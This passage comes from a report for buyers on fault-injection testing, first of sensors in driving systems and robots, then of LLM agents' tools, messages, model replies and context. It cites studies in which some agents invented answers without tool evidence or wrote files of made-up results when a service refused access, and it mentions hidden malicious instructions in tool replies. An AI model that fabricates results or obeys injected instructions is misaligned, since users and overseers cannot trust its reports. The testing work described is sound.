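| Extreme | 0.40 | 90% | 0.05 | 61% | 8% |

The toolkit from Possenti and colleagues applies a fault in bursts of consecutive frames. To simulate slow degradation, such as an ageing laser, it can also increase the fault's severity from mild to extreme over the recording.

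There is no common scale for the severity of sensor degradation. Lambertenghi and colleagues use five levels for cameras and three for LiDAR, so "level 3" is the middle of one scale and the top of the other. *Repair Before You Fuse* (2026) treats published scores from different corruption benchmarks only as context, because the benchmarks use different recipes, severity levels and scoring programs. A buyer comparing two vendors should therefore run both products on the same damaged recordings.

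Older benchmarks such as nuScenes-C and MultiCorrupt mostly scored object detection. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) introduced RoboDriveBench, which scores the path that the system plans from corrupted camera and LiDAR data. The data come from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. Simulated weather has to affect both sensors consistently. In *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026), fog blurs the images and removes distant LiDAR points, while night affects only the cameras.

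These tests suggest that LiDAR matters more than cameras for locating objects in three dimensions. The system in *MambaFusion* (2026) kept 85.2% of its detection score after losing all its cameras and 67.3% after losing the LiDAR. In *SB-BEVFusion* (2026), the new system scored 0.67 with both sensors and 0.64 with LiDAR alone, while the best of the compared systems scored 0.35 with cameras alone.

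A recording doesn't change in response to the software's output. If the software misses a parked van, the recorded car still follows its original route, and no collision occurs. Conversely, a missed detection lowers the score even if the software would have corrected it a moment later, with plenty of room to brake.

### Driving in a simulated world

In a simulator, the software's steering and braking determine what its sensors receive next, so the tester can count collisions instead of missed objects. *AVFI* (2018), by Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, who later built DriveFI, was an early tool for such tests. Their car drove through CARLA, an open-source city simulator, using one front camera and a neural network trained to imitate a driver. AVFI damaged each image on its way from the simulator to the network. It could also corrupt driving commands, alter the network's weights and delay data.

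The team measured completed trips, traffic violations and accidents per kilometre, and the time from injection to the first violation. This last measure shows how long the system has to notice the fault and recover. In preliminary results, the success rate and the number of violations varied more between scenarios under sensor faults.

AVFI's car had a single camera, so no other sensor could compensate for a dirty lens. FADE, the tool used on Apollo, tests software that combines cameras with LiDAR, and it models 16 camera faults and 8 LiDAR faults. For each fault, the team prepared 100 traffic scenarios and repeated the experiment ten times. Apollo first drove each scenario without a fault, and FADE injected the fault only if that drive had broken no safety rule. A genetic algorithm then adjusted the fault's settings, such as the length and angle of rain streaks, to bring Apollo closer to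 a collision and further from its original path.

The same disturbance had very different effects on the two sensors. The table gives the average number of safety violations per experiment.

| Disturbance | Camera | LiDAR |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor turned out of line | 0.6 | 95.0 |
| Sensor shifted on its mount | 0.6 | 90.6 |
| Strong light | 28.1 | 65.7 |
| Rain on the sensor (for LiDAR, also snow or mud) | 10.2 | 85.8 |

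FADE attributes the gap to how Apollo uses its sensors. Apollo takes distances from the LiDAR, so a tilted unit puts obstacles in the wrong place and the camera cannot correct the error. The robot arms in *OA-WAM*, by contrast, did much worse after their camera was moved, so a buyer should not assume that another machine has Apollo's tolerance. Apollo's worst camera fault was a broken lens, with 34.2 violations. A reddish tint made Apollo read green traffic lights as red and stop, and a yellowish tint made it read yellow lights as green and drive on.

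As with DriveFI, these counts come from a search and are not failure rates. They also mix very different outcomes: a violation could be a collision, holding up another road user, or not reaching the destination. If a car had detected its tilted LiDAR and pulled over, that would have counted as a violation, although a buyer might want that response.

A human driver can also hide the effect of a fault. In *Strategic Resilience Evaluation of Neural Networks within Autonomous Vehicle Software*, Schmedding, Schowitz and colleagues flipped random bits in the neural networks of two driving systems. With openpilot, which returns control to the driver when it detects a problem, 2.6% of runs became hazardous and 0.1% ended in an accident, but the driver had to take over in 21.4%. The other system had no driver to fall back on, and 5.9% of its runs became hazardous, all of which ended in an accident.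 The buyer of an unattended delivery robot should therefore count requests for help as well as accidents.

To test in simulation, the vendor has to either supply software that can connect to the simulator or run the tests itself. The simulator's images also have to be realistic enough. Engineers from several companies, interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), said that a simulator suitable for testing planning may be unsuitable for testing perception, sensor effects or hardware timing. Shadows and reflections are hard to reproduce, so a simulated test of a dirty lens approximates the street as well as the dirt.

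### The real computer on a test bench

A hardware-in-the-loop bench repeats four steps many times a second:

1. A simulator calculates the positions of the vehicle, the people and the obstacles.
2. Sensor emulation converts this scene into the signals that real sensors would send, such as video on a camera cable, LiDAR packets on a network and wheel speeds on the vehicle's data bus.
3. The real computer processes these signals and sends out steering, throttle and brake commands.
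4. The bench reads the commands and calculates how the vehicle would move, which changes the scene for the next round.

The bench in *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* also has a physical steering wheel and pedals, so a person can drive. In *Representative Dataset Generation Framework for AI-based Failure Analysis during real-time Validation* (2026), the tester chooses each fault's location, type, start time and duration, and can inject several at once. The bench samples the signals every hundredth of a second.

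Testers can insert a fault on the wire or in the message. A switch can cut the wire from a sensor or connect it to ground, which tests whether the computer detects an electrical fault. A program can change a value in a message on the data bus without modifying the computer, for example by multiplying the vehicle's speed by 1.2. ASTAA similarly changes values passed between software modules. Many vehicle messages include a checksum and a counter, which the program must also update. Otherwise, the computer discards the message, and the test covers a lost message instead of a wrong speed.

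*Fault Injection Testing MIL*, published by the vehicle-testing standards body ASAM, describes a test for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. The system must not brake hard when its distance sensor fails. The lead car accelerates to 40 km/h in eight seconds, with the test car 40 metres behind. Two seconds later, the tester replaces the measured distance with 0 or NaN, the two values a failed sensor would probably send. The test continues for five seconds, and the tester checks whether the car braked harder than allowed.

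In ASAM's version, the cruise control is still a software model on an ordinary computer. This setup can test hundreds of faults a minute before any hardware exists, but it cannot show whether a backup circuit takes over or whether the device withstands physical stress. A test bench can check the backup circuit, though it still feeds the computer artificial sensor data. No water reaches a lens, so the bench cannot show how droplets spread on the glass or whether a wiper clears them.

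The vendor has to lend the buyer a computer and explain its connectors and messages. Few buyers own a suitable test bench, so most would watch a test at the vendor's site or pay a laboratory to run one.

### Why timing matters

Unlike a simulator, a moving robot cannot pause while its software computes. Safety engineers call the time between a fault and the point at which it becomes dangerous the fault-tolerant time interval. In *Fault Injection method for Safety and Controllability Evaluation of Automated Driving*, Juez Uriagereka, Lattarulo and colleagues measured this interval for a simulated city car taking a bend at up to 45 km/h. The car was 1.19 metres wide and the lane 2.5 metres, so the car could drift (2.5 − 1.19) / 2 = 0.655 metres before leaving the lane. It could tolerate a permanent failure of its satellite positioning for 177 milliseconds, or 2.2 metres of travel at 45 km/h.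 A monitor that took 300 milliseconds to detect the failure would be too late, but it would pass a test that checked only whether the failure was detected.

Correct data can still be dangerous if they arrive late. With AVFI, delaying the car's response to the network's decisions by 30 frames (two seconds at 15 frames a second) greatly increased the number of violations. In *FaultGene*, the bench delays the time stamps of sensor data, and a frame counts as lost if the delay exceeds what the perception software can handle.

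The injection program can itself cause delays. Lambertenghi and colleagues replayed recordings on their car's computers to time each of their 72 faults. They allowed 33 milliseconds for a camera image and 200 for a LiDAR scan. Most camera faults met the limit, but 11 of the 31 LiDAR faults exceeded it at least once. Two detailed snow models averaged 22 and 36 seconds per scan. On the road, the car would have received almost no LiDAR data, and the slow program, not the snow, would have caused any crash. A simplified snow model took 1.6 milliseconds. Buyers should ask how much delay the injector adds, and compare the results with a run in which it passes the data through unchanged.

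### Degrading the real machine

Lambertenghi and colleagues next ran the fast injectors in a Volkswagen Passat driving at 20 km/h on a public street. The injectors degraded the live sensor data with artificial dirt before it reached the driving software, so the test included the car's real brakes and steering. The driving software needed no changes, but a commercial vendor would have to allow access to the network between the sensors and the computer.

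Testers need no such access to degrade a sensor with tape, mud or water. The FADE team covered parts of a camera lens with paper, scattered coloured confetti on it, turned and shifted the LiDAR, and shone a powerful torch at the vehicle. They used cardboard boxes to represent other road users. They left out faults that would have damaged the sensors, such as a broken lens.

The buyer can measure stopping distance, contact with a dummy, deviation from the planned path and the delay before an alarm. Physical faults are harder to repeat exactly because water runs off, fog thickens and the sun moves. The team should photograph the lens before and after every run and, in fog, record the distance at which a marker board disappears. Testing at low speed with cardboard boxes is safer, but a robot that stops for a box at walking pace may not stop for a child when travelling at full speed.

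Interference with satellite navigation is harder to test, since most countries forbid unlicensed jamming. Military buyers can test on approved ranges. A civilian buyer can cover the antenna with metal foil, which shows how the robot copes with losing the satellite signal but not with receiving a false one.

Synthetic and real dirt can give different results. The camera-based system in the Passat completed its route with synthetic raindrops at the highest severity. With real raindrops, it failed in all three runs, after 35% to 61% of the route. Those runs used a longer route, which may explain part of the difference. A buyer who saw only the synthetic result would have expected the car to cope with rain.

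The same team then trained a second version of the system on artificially damaged images. This version completed all 12 runs on wet ground, with mud on the windscreen, in low sun and with raindrops, while the original completed one. Training and testing took place on the same street, so the improvement may be smaller elsewhere. But fairly crude image effects were enough to produce it, so a buyer whose robot fails in rain or glare can reasonably ask the vendor to try the same training and repeat the test.

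### Does worse perception mean worse driving?

A vendor may offer tests on recorded data as evidence of safety because they cost little to run. This would be reasonable if faults that damaged perception more also made driving more dangerous.

The best evidence comes from the Passat, because Lambertenghi and colleagues tested the same faults on recorded data and on the road. They studied two systems, one that used a neural network to convert camera images directly into steering commands and one that detected obstacles with LiDAR and then planned a path around them. On recorded data, they measured how much each fault changed the camera system's steering command and what share of its original detections the LiDAR system still made.

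The rank correlation with the failure rate on the road was 0.56 for the change in steering and 0.40 for lost LiDAR detections, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Both correlations are moderate, but the recordings were a poor guide to the worst faults. None of the five combinations of fault and severity that changed the steering most was among the five with the highest failure rate on the road. For LiDAR, two of the five were.

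Some individual results on the road were the opposite of what the recordings suggested. Lambertenghi and colleagues thinned out the LiDAR points in two ways. The car completed its route at the highest severity with the method that left 74% of the detections on average, but crashed at two of the three severities with the one that left 97%. A camera filter that barely changed the steering on recorded data led to a collision after 96% of the route. The team did only 119 road runs with injected faults, roughly one per condition, so chance probably explains some of these reversals.

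During the LiDAR runs, nearby vehicles vanished from the car's map for a few frames and then reappeared, so the planner had to keep changing its path. In the runs it completed, the system still detected at least 94% of the vehicles within five metres on average, but a short gap at the wrong moment can be enough to cause a collision.

*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that standard accuracy scores also count all errors alike, although missing a pedestrian ahead is worse than missing a car parked behind. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) measured how much the type of error matters. They bypassed the sensors and altered the list of objects that a simulated car's perception system passed to its controller. They ran 18,356 simulations of the car crossing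 a junction without traffic lights while other vehicles passed.

| Error in the object list | Odds of a collision, relative to no injected error |
|---|---|
| Missed objects | 5.2 |
| Blind region | 4.9 |
| Objects at the wrong angle | 2.5 |
| Objects that do not exist | 2.2 |
| Late information | 1.8 |
| Objects shifted in a straight line | 1.5 (not statistically significant) |

Missed objects raised the car's crash rate from about 1% of runs without injected errors to roughly 6%. The ranking of errors applies to one junction and a deliberately simple controller. Shifted objects might matter more for a robot on a narrow pavement, because it passes within centimetres of walls and people.

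A better measure of performance on recorded data could predict driving more closely. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results for driving systems without injected faults. The distance between the planned path and a human driver's path was a poor predictor. The system with the smallest distance had the second-worst driving score of seven. A score that combined collisions, staying on the road and progress had a rank correlation of 0.90 with simulated driving performance across eight systems. The correlation for the collision part alone was 0.45, partly because nearly all the systems scored above 98% on it.

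This is encouraging, but eight systems is a small sample, and nobody has shown that the relation holds when a lens is covered. For now, a bad result on damaged recordings gives the buyer good reason to question the vendor, but a good result is only weak evidence that the system drives safely. The buyer also should not rely on recordings alone to choose which faults to try on the real machine, because for the Passat's camera system this would have missed all five of the worst faults.

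### From simulation to the real machine

Simulated driving accounts for the vehicle's reactions, so it should predict the real vehicle's behavior better than recordings do. FADE tested this for five faults. For each fault, it chose ten of Apollo's simulated failures, recreated the situations for a real vehicle running Apollo, and counted how many failures recurred. It repeated the selection five times.

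| Fault | Simulated failures that recurred, on average | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Lens partly covered | 60% | 50–70% |
| Confetti on the lens | 62% | 50–70% |
| LiDAR shifted | 80% | 70–90% |
| LiDAR turned | 82% | 70–90% |
| Strong light on both sensors | 92% | 80–100% |

A simulated failure is therefore worth taking seriously, especially one involving the LiDAR. But about four in ten of the failures with a covered lens did not recur, so a vendor who disputes a simulated result may be right. The buyer can settle the dispute by repeating the test on the real machine.

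An acceptance decision depends more on passes than on failures, but the FADE team rechecked only failures, and chose faults that had caused many violations in simulation. Nobody checked whether a real vehicle copes as well as Apollo did in the simulator, where it handled a dusty lens or a slightly turned camera almost perfectly. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, 2025) compared simulation, two mixed set-ups and real driving with a small-scale vehicle, and found conditions under which failures did not carry over from one to another. Agreement between simulation and real driving for one fault is therefore weak evidence that they will agree for another.

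A buyer who receives simulation results from a vendor should repeat some of the failures and a random sample of the passes on site. For the delivery robot, this might mean ten situations with half the front lens covered, five of which it passed in simulation. If the robot hits the dummy in one of those five, the buyer should stop relying on the simulator for camera faults and spend the remaining time testing them on the pavement.

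## Corrupting the tools, messages and context of software agents

A software agent is a program, built on a language model, that carries out tasks by calling software tools. Testers corrupt the data it receives from other programs. Much of their method comes from chaos engineering, the practice of injecting failures into live services.

### Chaos engineering

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) traces the practice to Netflix, whose engineers wrote a program called Chaos Monkey that shut down the company's servers at random during working hours. This tested whether customers' films would keep playing after the loss of a server, while engineers were at their desks to repair the service if it failed.

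A chaos experiment starts with a steady-state hypothesis. The engineers choose a measurement that shows whether the service is working, such as the number of films that customers start each second, and predict that it will stay in its normal range during the fault. They inject the fault for a small share of customers and compare them with a similar group that they leave alone. Because these are real customers, the engineers start with few of them and a short fault, and set the experiment to stop automatically if the measurement drops too far.

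A buyer testing a vendor's agent has no customers using it yet, so the faults can be severe and last all day. But an agent that reacts badly to a fault might still email real people or pay out real money, so the buyer should connect it to dummy accounts and a test copy of the payment system. The buyer also has no normal traffic to establish the agent's steady state, so it has to measure that by running the same tasks without faults.

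Netflix could repeat its experiments and fix the problems they revealed, but an acceptance test may happen only once. The buyer therefore needs to decide beforehand what counts as acceptable. AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business for companies that run agents, recommends written criteria for each scenario, which a buyer can also use. These criteria state which fallback should start, how much degradation is acceptable and how long recovery may take.

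### What a tester can corrupt

Suppose a retailer wants to buy an agent that answers questions about orders and issues refunds. To handle one request, the agent might look up the order, search the returns policy, issue a refund and send an email.

| What the tester corrupts | Example | Who usually has access |
|---|---|---|
| Tool reply | The order system returns the wrong price | Buyer |
| Timing | The payment system answers after 30 seconds, or never | Buyer |
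| Retrieved document | The search returns last year's returns policy | Buyer |
| Instructions | The agent's standing instructions omit the refund limit | Buyer or vendor |
| Memory | A stored note gives the customer's old address | Vendor |
| Reply from the language model | The text breaks off halfway | Vendor |
| Message between agents | A list of returned items arrives without its last item | Vendor |

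The buyer often owns the tools, since the agent has to work with the retailer's own order and payment systems. The buyer can then corrupt the tools' replies without access to the agent's internals, but needs the vendor's help for the last three rows. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes software that a vendor could use for some of this. It injects faults into model calls, tool calls and messages between agents, and marks each fault on the ordinary record of the run, so an engineer can see what the agent did next.

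### One call through an injecting proxy

A proxy is a program that sits between two others and passes their messages on. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, built one called MCP-Injector. It works with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface through which agents call tools, and needs no changes to the agent or the tools. If the refund agent looks up order 4417, the call passes through four stages:

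1. **Observe.** The proxy reads the name of the tool, the order number and the context of the call.
2. **Decide.** It checks whether an earlier fault still applies. If none does, it draws one from the fault profile. The random draws start from a fixed number, the seed, so the same seed and the same sequence of calls produce the same faults.
3. **Act.** It forwards the request to the order system, receives a price of £40 and changes it to £90. To imitate an error message, it answers the agent itself and never contacts the order system. To imitate a silent tool, it simply doesn't answer.
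4. **Record.** It logs the injected fault.

The proxy itself could disturb the agent, as the slow snow models did in the Passat. Iannillo and colleagues therefore ran every task once without the proxy and once with the proxy passing everything through unchanged. The proxy added an estimated 0.1 to 0.5 seconds per call, but the scores did not differ significantly.

The log matters because an agent may never make the call that the tester planned to corrupt. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) picks the tool to disable from each task's known solution, yet two of its four faults occurred in only 71% and 74% of their trials. A buyer who counts trials in which the fault never occurred as passes would overrate the agent.

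### MCP-Injector's fault profile

Iannillo and colleagues based their fault profile on public bug reports. They gathered recent issues and proposed changes from 1,774 code repositories for MCP tools. After removing duplicates, build problems and text in other languages, they had 57,240 discussion threads. A language model, GPT-4o, sorted each thread by type of failure and persistence. Two researchers checked a sample of 117 threads by hand, and a third settled disagreements.

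Only 14,829 of the threads described failures, and 13,824 of those were clear enough to use. They gave the following proportions.

| What the agent receives | Share of the profile |
|---|---|
| An error message | 71.2% |
| A wrong answer in the right format | 13.7% |
| No reply at all | 8.2% |
| An answer in the wrong format | 4.0% |
| A late reply | 1.5% |
| A nearly correct answer | 1.4% |

In the profile, 91.3% of faults are permanent, 8.0% intermittent and 0.75% transient. Brief faults probably make up a much larger share in real services, because developers report a tool that fails every time but usually carry on if it fails once and then works. Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge this bias and call the result a stress profile. It gives the relative frequency of reported faults but no rate per call or per day, so a buyer cannot use it to forecast failures. The retailer's own server logs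 would be a better source for both the share of brief faults and the failure rate.

### What happened to the agents

The experiment used 25 tasks, three frameworks for building agents, and two open-weight language models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B. Each combination ran three times under each of three conditions (no proxy, an idle proxy and a proxy injecting faults), for a total of 1,350 runs, 450 of them in the fault condition.

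Another language model, GPT-4o mini, graded the results. The average score for completing the task fell from 8.08 out of 10 with the idle proxy to 3.23 with faults. Unfinished runs scored zero, but they explain little of the drop, because the average still fell from 8.26 to 3.53 among tasks that the agents finished under both conditions.

The size of the drop depends heavily on how the faults worked. Once the proxy had drawn a permanent fault, it applied that fault to every later call, whichever tool the agent used. After 57% of the failed calls, the agent called a different tool next, which would be sensible if only one tool were broken but could not help in this experiment. When every tool returned an error message, the best an agent could do was report the problem. One agent did so, saying that it couldn't run the map search and offering to try another approach, and the judge gave it zero.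 A retailer might well have preferred that reply to a guess. The fall to 3.23 therefore shows more about how much the agents depended on their tools than about how well they handled the loss of one.

In the reasoning records the team examined, no agent distinguished a permanent fault from a temporary one. The agents tended to assume they had formatted the request badly and tried again with small changes. The longest such series had 12 consecutive retries.

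The larger model completed 205 of its 225 runs with faults (91.1%), and the smaller one completed 215 of 225 (95.6%). This gap is weak evidence that larger models cope worse. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is −0.2 to 9.3 percentage points, and about half of the gap was present without faults, when the models completed 96.9% and 99.1% of their runs. The larger model also encountered more faults per run, and when it finished, its answers scored slightly higher (3.68 against 3.26). The results do not show that size helped, but they do not rule out a modest benefit.

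Some agents gave plausible answers without evidence from the tools, in 27 of the 450 runs with faults and 21 of the 450 with the idle proxy, so faults were not the main cause. In 17 of the 27, the agent made no tool call, so the proxy had nothing to corrupt. In one of these runs, the agent converted units from memory and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task. This may be harmless for unit conversion, but an agent that answers from memory about a customer's order is inventing the answer. The retailer can catch this by checking that the log shows a lookup for every statement about an order.

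Both models came from the same family, and each task used the tools of a single server. The faults that fired were even more skewed than the profile, with only nine of 1,905 being transient or intermittent, so the experiment hardly tested recovery from a brief outage. A buyer can still use the proxy with a different profile, in which one tool fails at a time and most faults clear after a few calls.

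### Replies that look normal

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) compares faults that an agent can recognise from an error message with faults that return wrong data. It first records a run with working tools, then runs the agent again, replaying the recorded replies but changing exactly one. This makes it easier to attribute a difference between the two runs to the fault.

The tests covered five agents, with ten scenarios for each type of fault. The visible faults were timeouts, error messages, refused permissions and changed data fields. The wrong data were outdated, contradictory, irrelevant or empty.

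| Agent | Visible faults handled, of 40 | Wrong data handled, of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 39 | 29 |
| Gemini, simple version | 40 | 19 |
| Gemini, with step-by-step reasoning | 40 | 19 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 39 | 15 |
| Llama | 26 | 13 |

In one scenario, a user asked for the current population of India, and the tool returned the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion along with the year. Three agents presented this figure as current, and the other two gave a recent figure of about 1.43 billion.

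The agents' good record with visible faults can be reconciled with MCP-Injector's results, because AgentCheck passes an agent that admits a timeout and invents nothing, whereas the judge used with MCP-Injector mostly rewarded completed tasks. The two experiments also suggest that a buyer should not adopt the bug-report profile unchanged. Of the faults drawn from it, 71% would be error messages, which most agents in AgentCheck handled well, and far fewer would be wrong data.

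Automatic retries raised Llama's score on timeouts from 3 to 10 out of 10, but its score on outdated data stayed at 3 or 4 with every repair Mazumder and Lia tried. They wrote the wrong-data scenarios themselves and call their findings on them a hypothesis. The pattern is plausible because a retry only helps if the second reply is better than the first.

*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) lists faults worth copying. In each one, the API returns a well-formed reply with a success code. A search may drop its last result, ignore a filter or treat "and" as "or". If the refund agent asks for one customer's orders from March and the order system ignores the month, the agent may refund the wrong purchase.

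A fair test has to include a clue to the error, such as a date outside March or a total that doesn't match the list. If the order system returns a plausible wrong price and no other source contradicts it, no agent could detect the error. Such a trial can show the consequences of the error, but it would be unreasonable to fail the agent for missing it.

### ReliabilityBench and small differences

Gupta's ReliabilityBench combines faults with two other sources of trouble, chance and wording. It describes an agent by a function of three variables:

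R(k, ε, λ) = the average, over all tasks, of the probability that *k* runs out of *k* succeed.

Here ε is how strongly the tester has reworded the request, and λ is how often tool calls fail. Comparing R for different numbers of runs, *k*, shows whether an agent is consistent. If the agent has a 90% chance of succeeding at every task, independently on each run, R is 0.9 for one run, 0.81 for two and 0.43 for eight. If it always succeeds on nine tasks and always fails on the tenth, R stays at 0.9 however large *k* is. The retailer could give that tenth kind of task to a person, but it couldn't do this for an agent that fails unpredictably.

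Gupta calls R a reliability surface, but measured it at only six points, combining three levels of rewording with two levels of faults, with two runs per task. At the higher fault level, about 17.5% of calls failed. A task with two calls then has a 32% chance of at least one fault, and a task with five calls has a 62% chance, so tasks with more calls get a harder test. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, R was 96.9% without rewording or faults and 84.0% with both at their highest tested level.

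The paper also compares the ReAct design, which alternates between reasoning and tool calls, with Reflexion, which adds a step in which the agent reviews its own failures. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults (80.9%) and Reflexion from 35 of 52 (67.3%). Gupta concludes that ReAct recovers better, but gives no confidence interval. A standard 95% interval for the 13.5-point gap runs from about −3.5 to +30.5 points, so ReAct may be much better or slightly worse. Even this interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the faults as independent, although several may have occurred in the same run.

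The ranking of fault types is also uncertain. Agents succeeded in 79 of 80 runs with timeouts (98.75%) and 75 of 80 with rate limits (93.75%), in which a service temporarily refuses further requests. A difference this small between two vendors would give a buyer little reason to prefer either.

### Lost replies and repeated actions

The retailer's most expensive fault may be a lost reply. The agent requests a refund and the payment system pays it, but the confirmation never arrives. If the agent tries again, the customer may receive the money twice. If it assumes the refund went through when the request itself was lost, the customer receives nothing.

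*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) tested the runtime, the part of an agent that carries out the actions the model proposes. In one set of trials, Xu let the action take effect and then dropped or delayed the reply. Three simple runtimes each repeated the action in 66 of 100 trials, and a more careful one never did. The experiment replayed 96 saved model responses, so it does not show whether a live model would choose to retry.

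The figure of 66 depends on the mix of actions. The simple runtimes repeated every new alert and ticket update. They never repeated a case status change, because the receiving system checked the current status and rejected the second request. A buyer should therefore test each kind of action separately, starting with those that move money.

The careful runtime gave each action an identifier, and the receiving system carried out each identified action only once. This property, called idempotency, prevents duplicates but does not reveal whether the first attempt succeeded, so the runtime also queried the receiving system after each fault. When Xu switched off this check, no duplicates appeared, but the outcome remained uncertain in every trial observed. With all the safeguards on, the runtime ran at about one seventh the speed of the simplest version. That could matter for an agent that handles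 thousands of actions an hour, but hardly for one that issues a few refunds.

For this test, the retailer's proxy has to forward the refund request to the payment system and discard only the reply. MCP-Injector's silent fault is unsuitable because it stops the request from reaching the payment system. Afterwards, the retailer should count the refunds in the payment system's own records, since the agent's log may show only one.

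### How an error message reaches the model

A language model receives its work as a conversation made up of the user's messages, its own replies and the results of its tool calls. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and showed that the position of an error message in this conversation can change what the model does next.

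In Woo and colleagues' first study, the right response to a temporary error was to repeat the call. When the error message was in the tool result, where agents normally find it, five of six models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases. After the researchers removed the failed call from the conversation and restated the error in a note within the user's message, the same five models responded correctly almost every time.

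However, removing the failed call made Llama-3.3-70B much less likely to stop after an error that no retry could fix. It correctly stopped in only 2% of cases, compared with 95% with the normal format. Keeping the failed call and adding the note as a new user message raised the rate to 100%.

They built this last format into the software that runs the model. On a public set of tasks with failing tools, it raised success after visible errors by 14.2 points for small models and 10.5 for larger ones. It made no measurable difference on the tasks from *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*. They also tested it on a coding agent that had to fetch data from a service that refused access. The agent wrote a file of invented results in 5 of 12 runs with the normal format, but reported the problem in all 12 with the new one. Twelve runs is a small sample, but inventing data is serious enough that a buyer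 should try the same test.

A vendor can therefore change how an agent handles faults without changing its language model, and an update to the surrounding software can make an agent that tested well handle them worse. The buyer should test the complete product and inject the fault at the tool, so that the vendor's own software formats the error message. A repair for one fault also needs testing against others. For temporary errors, Woo and colleagues used a note telling the model that a retry should succeed. They point out that this is dangerous for payments, because a retry after a lost reply could pay a customer twice.

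### Faults in the model's replies

The agent also depends on the service that runs its language model. AgentChaos, a package released in 2026, intercepts the replies from that service and can delay, empty, shorten or garble them. It has 65 fault configurations, including single faults, short bursts and faults in every call. The figures below show how many percentage points four agent systems lost on a set of programming problems, averaged over the faults.

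| Language model | MapCoder | EvoMAC | AutoGen | MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 49.3 | 23.5 | 21.4 | 18.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.6 | 18.5 | 19.4 | 24.2 |
| Seed-1.8 | 46.8 | 20.6 | 20.0 | 19.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 46.5 | 19.9 | 15.4 | 17.7 |

In these figures, the ranking of the systems differs between models, although the project's website claims it is identical for all four. MAD lost the second most with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the least with GPT-5.2. MapCoder was clearly the most fragile with every model. It is a pipeline in which each stage works from the previous stage's output, so one bad reply can spoil everything after it.

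Shortened replies did the most harm. According to the AgentChaos documentation, systems usually retry after a crash but can mistake a shortened or empty reply for a complete one. Diagnostic methods correctly identified shortened replies in only 4.3% of cases.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 are stronger than the models in the other experiments described here, but vendors now build on newer models, which may notice an outdated census figure or a truncated sentence more often. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how a current product will perform, and the buyer should repeat the tests with the exact model version that the vendor will deliver.

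### Faults in messages between agents

Some products divide the work among several agents. In the retailer's case, one agent might read the order history, another might check it against the returns policy, and a third might decide on the refund. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) injected faults into the messages between such agents in more than 29,000 runs, covering 100 tasks and three language models. Of the 15,882 faults that reached their target, 80.2% ended in a failed task.

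About a fifth of the failures for which Zhou and colleagues had complete records were silent, meaning that they gave no immediate sign of trouble. The share was 76.2% when part of a message was missing and zero when the final evidence never arrived. An agent waiting for a missing message eventually times out, but one that receives three items instead of four may continue. The researchers used a strict definition of success, and in one run they counted the task as failed despite a correct final answer because the message had lost some of the required evidence. A buyer who cares only about the answer would count fewer failures.

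The arrangement of the agents made a large difference. With faults injected, a chain of agents completed 3.3% of tasks and a group under a supervisor completed 3.2%. A third arrangement added a direct link from the agent that gathered the evidence to the agent that made the decision, and it completed 53.0%. Much of this advantage comes from the experiment's design, because the direct link carried a copy of the evidence made before the fault was injected. The link would have been useless if the same fault had reached both copies. When a vendor advertises a backup route, the buyer should ask for a test that corrupts both the main route and the backup.

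The effect of a fault also depended on when it occurred. In some website-administration tasks, Zhou and colleagues blocked the result of a tool call while the agent was still browsing. With DeepSeek as the model, the agent later received another table of data in 82 of 110 runs, and 74 of those succeeded. The 28 runs without a later table all failed. When they blocked the final handover of evidence, after browsing had ended, none of the runs without the direct line succeeded. A test of a multi-agent product should therefore include a fault in the last handover, when the agents can no longer collect the missing information.

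### Documents, instructions and memory

Agents usually receive retrieved documents in reply to a search, so AgentCheck's results on outdated and contradictory data are the closest guide. The retailer can put last year's returns policy next to the current one in the test copy of its document store, then ask the agent for a refund that only the old policy allows. Both documents should carry dates so that the agent can tell which is current.

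Faults in instructions range from clumsy wording to missing rules. In ReliabilityBench, rewording requests, adding irrelevant details to them and correcting them midway lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's success rate from 96.9% to 88.1%. The retailer can also delete the refund limit from the agent's standing instructions and request a refund of £5,000. If the agent pays, it has no other safeguard against excessive refunds. Malicious instructions hidden in a tool's reply need a separate test, because an attacker would adapt them to the agent.

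The agent's context, the text that the model can read at a given moment, can also lose information. Many products delete old tool results to save space. In Woo and colleagues' experiment, removing one failed call made Llama-3.3-70B carry on when it should have stopped, which suggests that such deletion can be risky. But they also cite an experiment with very small models in which keeping a record of the failed call raised the chance of repeating it from 6% to 54%. The effect evidently varies between models, so the buyer has to test the specific product. One way is to give the agent an error it cannot fix, continue the conversation until the product starts deleting old text, and see whether the agent tries the same call again.

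The tester should write down exactly which faults they injected and when, because the cause of a failure may be hard to reconstruct later. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) collected 275 recorded runs from five agent systems, with ten types of fault, including an overfull context. The language models that examined the recordings were poor at identifying each fault's type and location.

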